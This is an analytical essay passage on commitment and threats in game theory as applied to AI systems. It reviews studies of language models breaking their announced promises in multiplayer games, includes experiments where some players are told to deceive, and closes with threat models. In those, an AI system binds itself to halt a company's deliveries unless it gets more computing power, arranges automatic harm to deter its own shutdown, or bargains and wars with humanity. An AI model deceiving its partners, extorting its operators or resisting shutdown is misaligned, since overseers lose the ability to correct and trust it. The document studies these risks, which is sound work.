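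The other driver can read the contract and see that the money is there, but it also has to check whether anyone has kept a key that can amend the contract. A program on a ledger can't detect whether a car has swerved, so someone has to report it, and that person could be bribed or make a mistake. The loss must also matter to whoever is in control. If the deposit belongs to the developer, and a crash would cost the developer more than the deposit, the developer will override the system and give up the deposit.

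An AI system can build a reputation without a commitment device, but its next action can damage that reputation. In Payne's simulated crises, GPT-5.2's record of restraint became a poor guide to its behavior as soon as a deadline approached. The theorem that a patient player can gain from imitating a fanatic also assumes that opponents keep meeting the same player. A new version of a model may behave differently under the same name, in which case its predecessor's record matters only if the developer has its own reputation to protect.

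### Promises that nothing enforces

Most experiments with language models test only whether the models do what they said they would do. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) reported on nine models in six one-round games, including the volunteer's dilemma, in which somebody has to accept a loss or everyone suffers a large one. The researchers assigned each model a public announcement, showed it what the other players had announced, and let it choose its action privately. The models broke their promises in 56.6 per cent of scenarios.

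Some of the broken promises did no harm. If two players have promised to volunteer, one can back out and get a higher payoff without hurting the group. The models also hadn't chosen their own promises, which may have made them easier to break. Another model, GPT-5.1, graded the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises, and most of it showed no awareness that the model was breaking a promise. That makes deliberate deceit a less likely explanation, but the other players can't rely on a promise that a model disregards, whether or not it meant to deceive them.

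*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up in July, let the models make their own promises. It put three models into groups of five for ten rounds of each game. In every round, each model wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose an action. The table shows how often models acted against their announcements when all five players were copies of the same model.

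| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 per cent (weakest link) | 61.9 per cent (volunteer's dilemma) |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3 per cent (weakest link) | 96.7 per cent (diner's dilemma) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2 per cent (shared fishery) | 98.6 per cent (El Farol bar) |

In the weakest-link game, the reward depends on the lowest effort anyone makes, so a player who expects the others to work hard wants to work hard too. Claude kept all its promises in this game, but it had little reason to break them. In the El Farol game, where going to a bar is enjoyable only if fewer than half the players go, Llama almost never did what it had announced. A customer who saw a model keep its word in one setting would learn little about how it would behave in another.

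The broken promises often already appeared in the private plan, more than 90 per cent of them in the conditions with the highest rates. Shi and colleagues caution that a written plan may not reflect the process that produces a model's choice.

### One announcement, two readings

The diner's dilemma shows what can happen when different models play each other. Five diners split a bill equally, and each orders a cheap or an expensive meal. In this experiment, the expensive meal is worth 5 more to the diner who orders it and adds 1.2 to everyone's share of the bill, so ordering it gains that diner 3.8 whatever the others do. But everyone gets 3 if all order the cheap meal, and only 2 if all order the expensive one.

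Five copies of GPT-5.2 promised to order the cheap meal, then ordered the expensive one and got 2 each. Five copies of Llama went against their announcements just as often, but they announced the expensive meal, ordered the cheap one and averaged 2.99.

In mixed groups, Llama did much worse. With four copies of GPT-5.2, a single Llama that announced first averaged 0.82, while the others averaged 2.37. With four copies of Claude, it averaged 0.02 and the others averaged 2.62. These averages would result if the majority always ordered the expensive meal and Llama ordered the cheap one in about 31 per cent of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52 per cent with Claude. Llama did even worse when it announced last, after hearing the others. The gap lasted through all ten rounds.

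Shi and colleagues explain that Llama treated announcements as binding, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treated them as just talk. The evidence is better for Llama, which ordered the cheap meal when the others said they would. GPT-5.2 and Claude ordered the expensive meal whatever Llama announced, but so would a diner who fully believed Llama, because the expensive meal is always more profitable. Testing whether those models believe a promise would require a game like Chicken, where believing it changes the best response. In El Farol, which is closer to Chicken, the gaps between models were small.

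When Claude and GPT-5.2 played each other, their announcements became honest but their behaviour didn't improve. In the first round, both usually promised to order the cheap meal and then ordered the expensive one. By the fourth, both were truthfully announcing the expensive meal, and their ratings of each other's trustworthiness had risen from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, but each still got a payoff of 2 a round.

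### A contract written into the prompt

Cobben and colleagues tried to give models a way to commit by adding text to their stories saying that the players had entered binding agreements. Without any added text, the six models in this test reached the best joint outcome 62 per cent of the time. The binding agreements raised this by only 3 percentage points, while a trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side raised it by 31 points.

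In the Chicken stories, the contracts raised the collision rate from 6 per cent to 38 per cent, and non-binding messages raised it to 26 per cent. When the text included a statement that the other side would swerve, the model often drove straight on.

A model that believes the other driver must swerve does best by holding course, as the theory of commitment predicts. But the contract was only words, so it could change what each model expected of the other while leaving both free to choose. A binding contract to swerve would have removed that choice and prevented the crash. The experiment therefore shows the danger of a commitment that the other side believes but nothing enforces. It doesn't show how the same models would behave under a binding contract.

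### Programs and strategies in full view

Other researchers have let models play games through programs that their opponents can read. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models could understand such programs by asking them whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a player who always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time with the strategies' names hidden, and 84 per cent of the time with every name in the code scrambled.

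Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm a misreading does. Suppose a driver in Chicken hands control to a program that always holds. The other driver recognises this 88 per cent of the time and otherwise holds too. With the usual payoffs, the first driver averages 3.2, compared with 2.25 in the mixed equilibrium. If a crash scores −100, that average falls to −8.9.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had the model Kimi-K2 write programs for both players. Each program played ten rounds, during which it could read the opposing program. Afterwards, each player could study the code it had just faced and write a new program, and this continued for ten programs. Some players had instructions to maximise their score, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive where it helped.

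The deceptive players didn't do substantially better than their opponents. The programs used each other's code most at the start, then relied increasingly on what the opponent had done. In the prisoner's dilemma, they became simpler and often resembled tit-for-tat. In a simulation where types spread according to their scores, populations of honest players and of deceivers were each stable. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid and can hurt each other by taking the wrong ones, the plain score-maximisers took over.

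A program in this experiment committed its author for only ten rounds. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also guaranteed that each program saw its opponent's real code. An outsider dealing with a company's AI system would have to find a way to check that the code they were shown was the code the system runs.

Glass made the strategies easier to read by writing them in ordinary language. In his game, one player has 60 units and must either keep them all or share them equally with another player. A language model makes the choice by reading both players' strategies and working out what the first player's strategy requires. Players swap roles, so one that keeps everything may later meet someone who has read its strategy and keeps everything in return. Sharing lowers a player's score by 0.68, and receiving a share raises it by 3.43, so a player gains by sharing with five others if that persuades one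 more to share. The table gives the best three and worst two of the nine strategies.

| Strategy | Rule | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share only with those who would share with it | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | Share with cooperators, but not with those who always share | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | Treat others as they would treat someone who always shares | 57.7 |
| Generous | Always share | 48.1 |
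| Selfish | Always take | 40.4 |

The selfish strategy is as unyielding as Bully, but it came last because nearly every player who read it took from it. Players exploited the generous strategy when they saw that it would share whatever they did. The best policies were fixed rules that responded to the other player, like Row's promise in Chicken to copy Column's move.

The results depend on the judge as well as the pool of strategies. When two Mirrors meet, each shares if the other would, so the rule allows both to share or both to take. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, chose sharing. Two other models agreed with it on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions, so this wasn't the quirk of one model, but players with a more suspicious judge might not have fared as well. The judge also carried out every strategy exactly as written, so Glass showed which commitments benefit players who can make them, but didn't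 test whether players can.

All these experiments measure promise-keeping, or the use of visible strategies, in small games played only for points. None gave a model a way to bind itself irrevocably outside the game and then tested whether an opponent believed the commitment.

### What a bound system could extract

The claim that an AI system would gain an advantage over people by binding itself therefore rests mostly on argument. Suppose a company relies on an AI system to run its deliveries. The system demands more computing power, which would cost the company 10, and has visibly bound itself to halt all deliveries if the company refuses. The halt would cost the company 100. A company that judges each decision on its merits will give in. Careful managers, expert advice and good information make this more certain, because they help the company see that refusing would cost more.

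One system may also deal with thousands of customers, each concerned mainly with its own case. Like the driver who met one opponent after another, the system could accept a loss from carrying out its threat against a few customers in order to get the rest to give in.

The extortion experiments described earlier suggest that people may give in to a program if they know they are playing against one and have time to learn. But the participants played for small sums, and the extortion was built into the rules of their game, so we can't infer from the results how a government or company would respond to an open threat.

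People can bind themselves too. A legislature could penalize any company that gives in to such a threat. The delivery company saves 90 by giving in, so a penalty above 90 would make refusing the better choice. If the system knew this before binding itself, it would gain nothing from the threat. Like the time lock on a bank vault, the law would take the decision away from the person under pressure. It would also stop the system from pressuring customers into giving in one at a time. A treaty could extend the rule to other countries and give its members a reason to object if one of them wanted an exception.

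Such a law would have to be in force before the system committed itself, and legislatures are slow. Schlegel and Sun note that legal contracts leave cases uncovered and are expensive to enforce. Statutes have similar weaknesses, and a government facing a large enough loss might also suspend its own law. Voluntary pledges are even easier to revise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

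### A threat invites shutdown

Unlike the drivers in Chicken, the company can also try to switch the system off. Suppose replacing the system costs 20 and the attempt to switch it off succeeds with probability *s*. If the attempt fails, the system carries out its threat and the company loses a further 100. The company's expected loss from trying is therefore 20 + 100(1 − *s*).

Shutting the system down is never worthwhile to avoid a single demand of 10, but a company that gives in once may expect more demands. If it expects five in all, shutting the system down is better when *s* is above 70 per cent. If it expects ten, *s* only has to be above 20 per cent. Making a threat also reveals that the system is willing to do harm, which gives the company reason to expect further trouble. A system that aims to keep running therefore has to weigh what it could extract against the risk of being shut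 down.

The system could try to remove this option by arranging for the harm to follow automatically if anyone shut it down, much as Perimeter was meant to retaliate after the Soviet leadership had died. Such an arrangement makes *s* smaller, so it matters a great deal whether people can interrupt a system before it makes one.

Schelling's distinction between threats and promises suggests that human control weakens an AI system's threats more than its promises. A company that can override or retrain its system has little to fear from the system's threats, because it can cancel them. The system's promises to the company can still be reliable, because the company has no wish to cancel promises made for its benefit. But this control protects only those who have it, since a developer could leave in place a threat against somebody else, such as a competitor, and might even have set it up.

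### Bargains that need commitment

The power to commit can also prevent conflict. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason strategically and are about as powerful as humanity. (Systems far more powerful than humanity would have little need to bargain.) He uses a model that political scientists developed to explain why states sometimes fight even though war destroys things both sides want.

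Suppose two sides are dividing a pot of resources. War would destroy a fifth of the pot and give the rest to the winner, and each side has an even chance of winning. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the pot to each, so both prefer any split between 40–60 and 60–40 to war. In general, if A wins with probability *p* and war destroys a fraction *d* of the pot, both prefer a split to war if A's share is between *p*(1 − *d*) and 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). The width of this range is *d*, the fraction war would destroy.

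This limits what a threat of war can achieve. If an AI system could bind itself to fight unless it got 59 per cent, people would accept 41 per cent, because they would expect only 40 from fighting. If it demanded 61, they would fight. Commitment can win the system almost everything the two sides save by avoiding war, but no more. If people had also bound themselves to demand 59, there would be a war that neither side wanted.

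Goldstein argues that the two sides could still fail to reach a deal, despite having so much to gain from one, if they disagree about who would win. If A puts its chance of winning at 70 per cent and B puts its own at 60 per cent, A insists on at least 56 per cent of the pot and B on at least 48, which adds up to more than the whole pot. Goldstein expects such disagreements to be unusually likely between people and AI systems, because test scores don't translate into chances of victory, there are no earlier wars to learn from, and people may refuse to believe that an AI system could be a serious opponent.

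Even if people and AI systems agree on the odds, they may not trust each other to keep a deal. This problem is most serious when one side is growing stronger. Suppose there are two periods, each with a pot worth 1. People have a 90 per cent chance of winning a war now, but only a 10 per cent chance in the second period, after AI systems have improved. A war now would destroy a fifth of each pot and give the winner the rest of both, so it is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44 to people.

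If people keep the peace, AI systems could later insist on at least 0.72 of the second pot, because they could expect that much from war by then. That leaves people with at most 0.28. Even if people receive the entire first pot, their total is at most 1.28, so they do better by attacking now.

Suppose the AI systems could bind themselves to take only 20 per cent of the pot in both periods. People would get 1.6 in total instead of 1.44, and the AI systems would get 0.4 instead of the 0.16 they could expect from a war now. Both sides gain, but only if people believe that the AI systems will still accept 20 per cent once they are strong enough to take much more. A reputation would be little help, because the promise covers a situation that has never arisen.

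Goldstein proposes reducing the need for such promises rather than having AI systems bind themselves in this way. He would slow the growth in AI capabilities, measure those capabilities better, and give AI systems a place in trade and democratic politics. He cites work by the political scientist James Fearon suggesting that rational opponents may be able to bargain through a gradual shift in power, but that sudden jumps are more dangerous. Goldstein argues from a model and from wars between states. Whether his argument applies to AI systems depends on whether they have conflicting goals and roughly human power.

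Commitment also matters during a war. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. A side should therefore hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. States have managed to hold back partly by relying on obvious limits, such as borders, civilians and the ban on nuclear weapons. An AI system may have no cities or civilians for humans to spare in return, and its data centres may stand inside human cities. Goldstein suggests creating matching limits deliberately, for instance by giving AI systems their own territory or publishing in advance how much each kind of attack would harm them.

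Agreements are hardest to reach when they change the balance of power between the parties. If an AI system accepts an off switch in return for some concession, it becomes weaker, and people could then take the concession back. The system would have to believe that they won't, so people are the ones who need a way to bind themselves.
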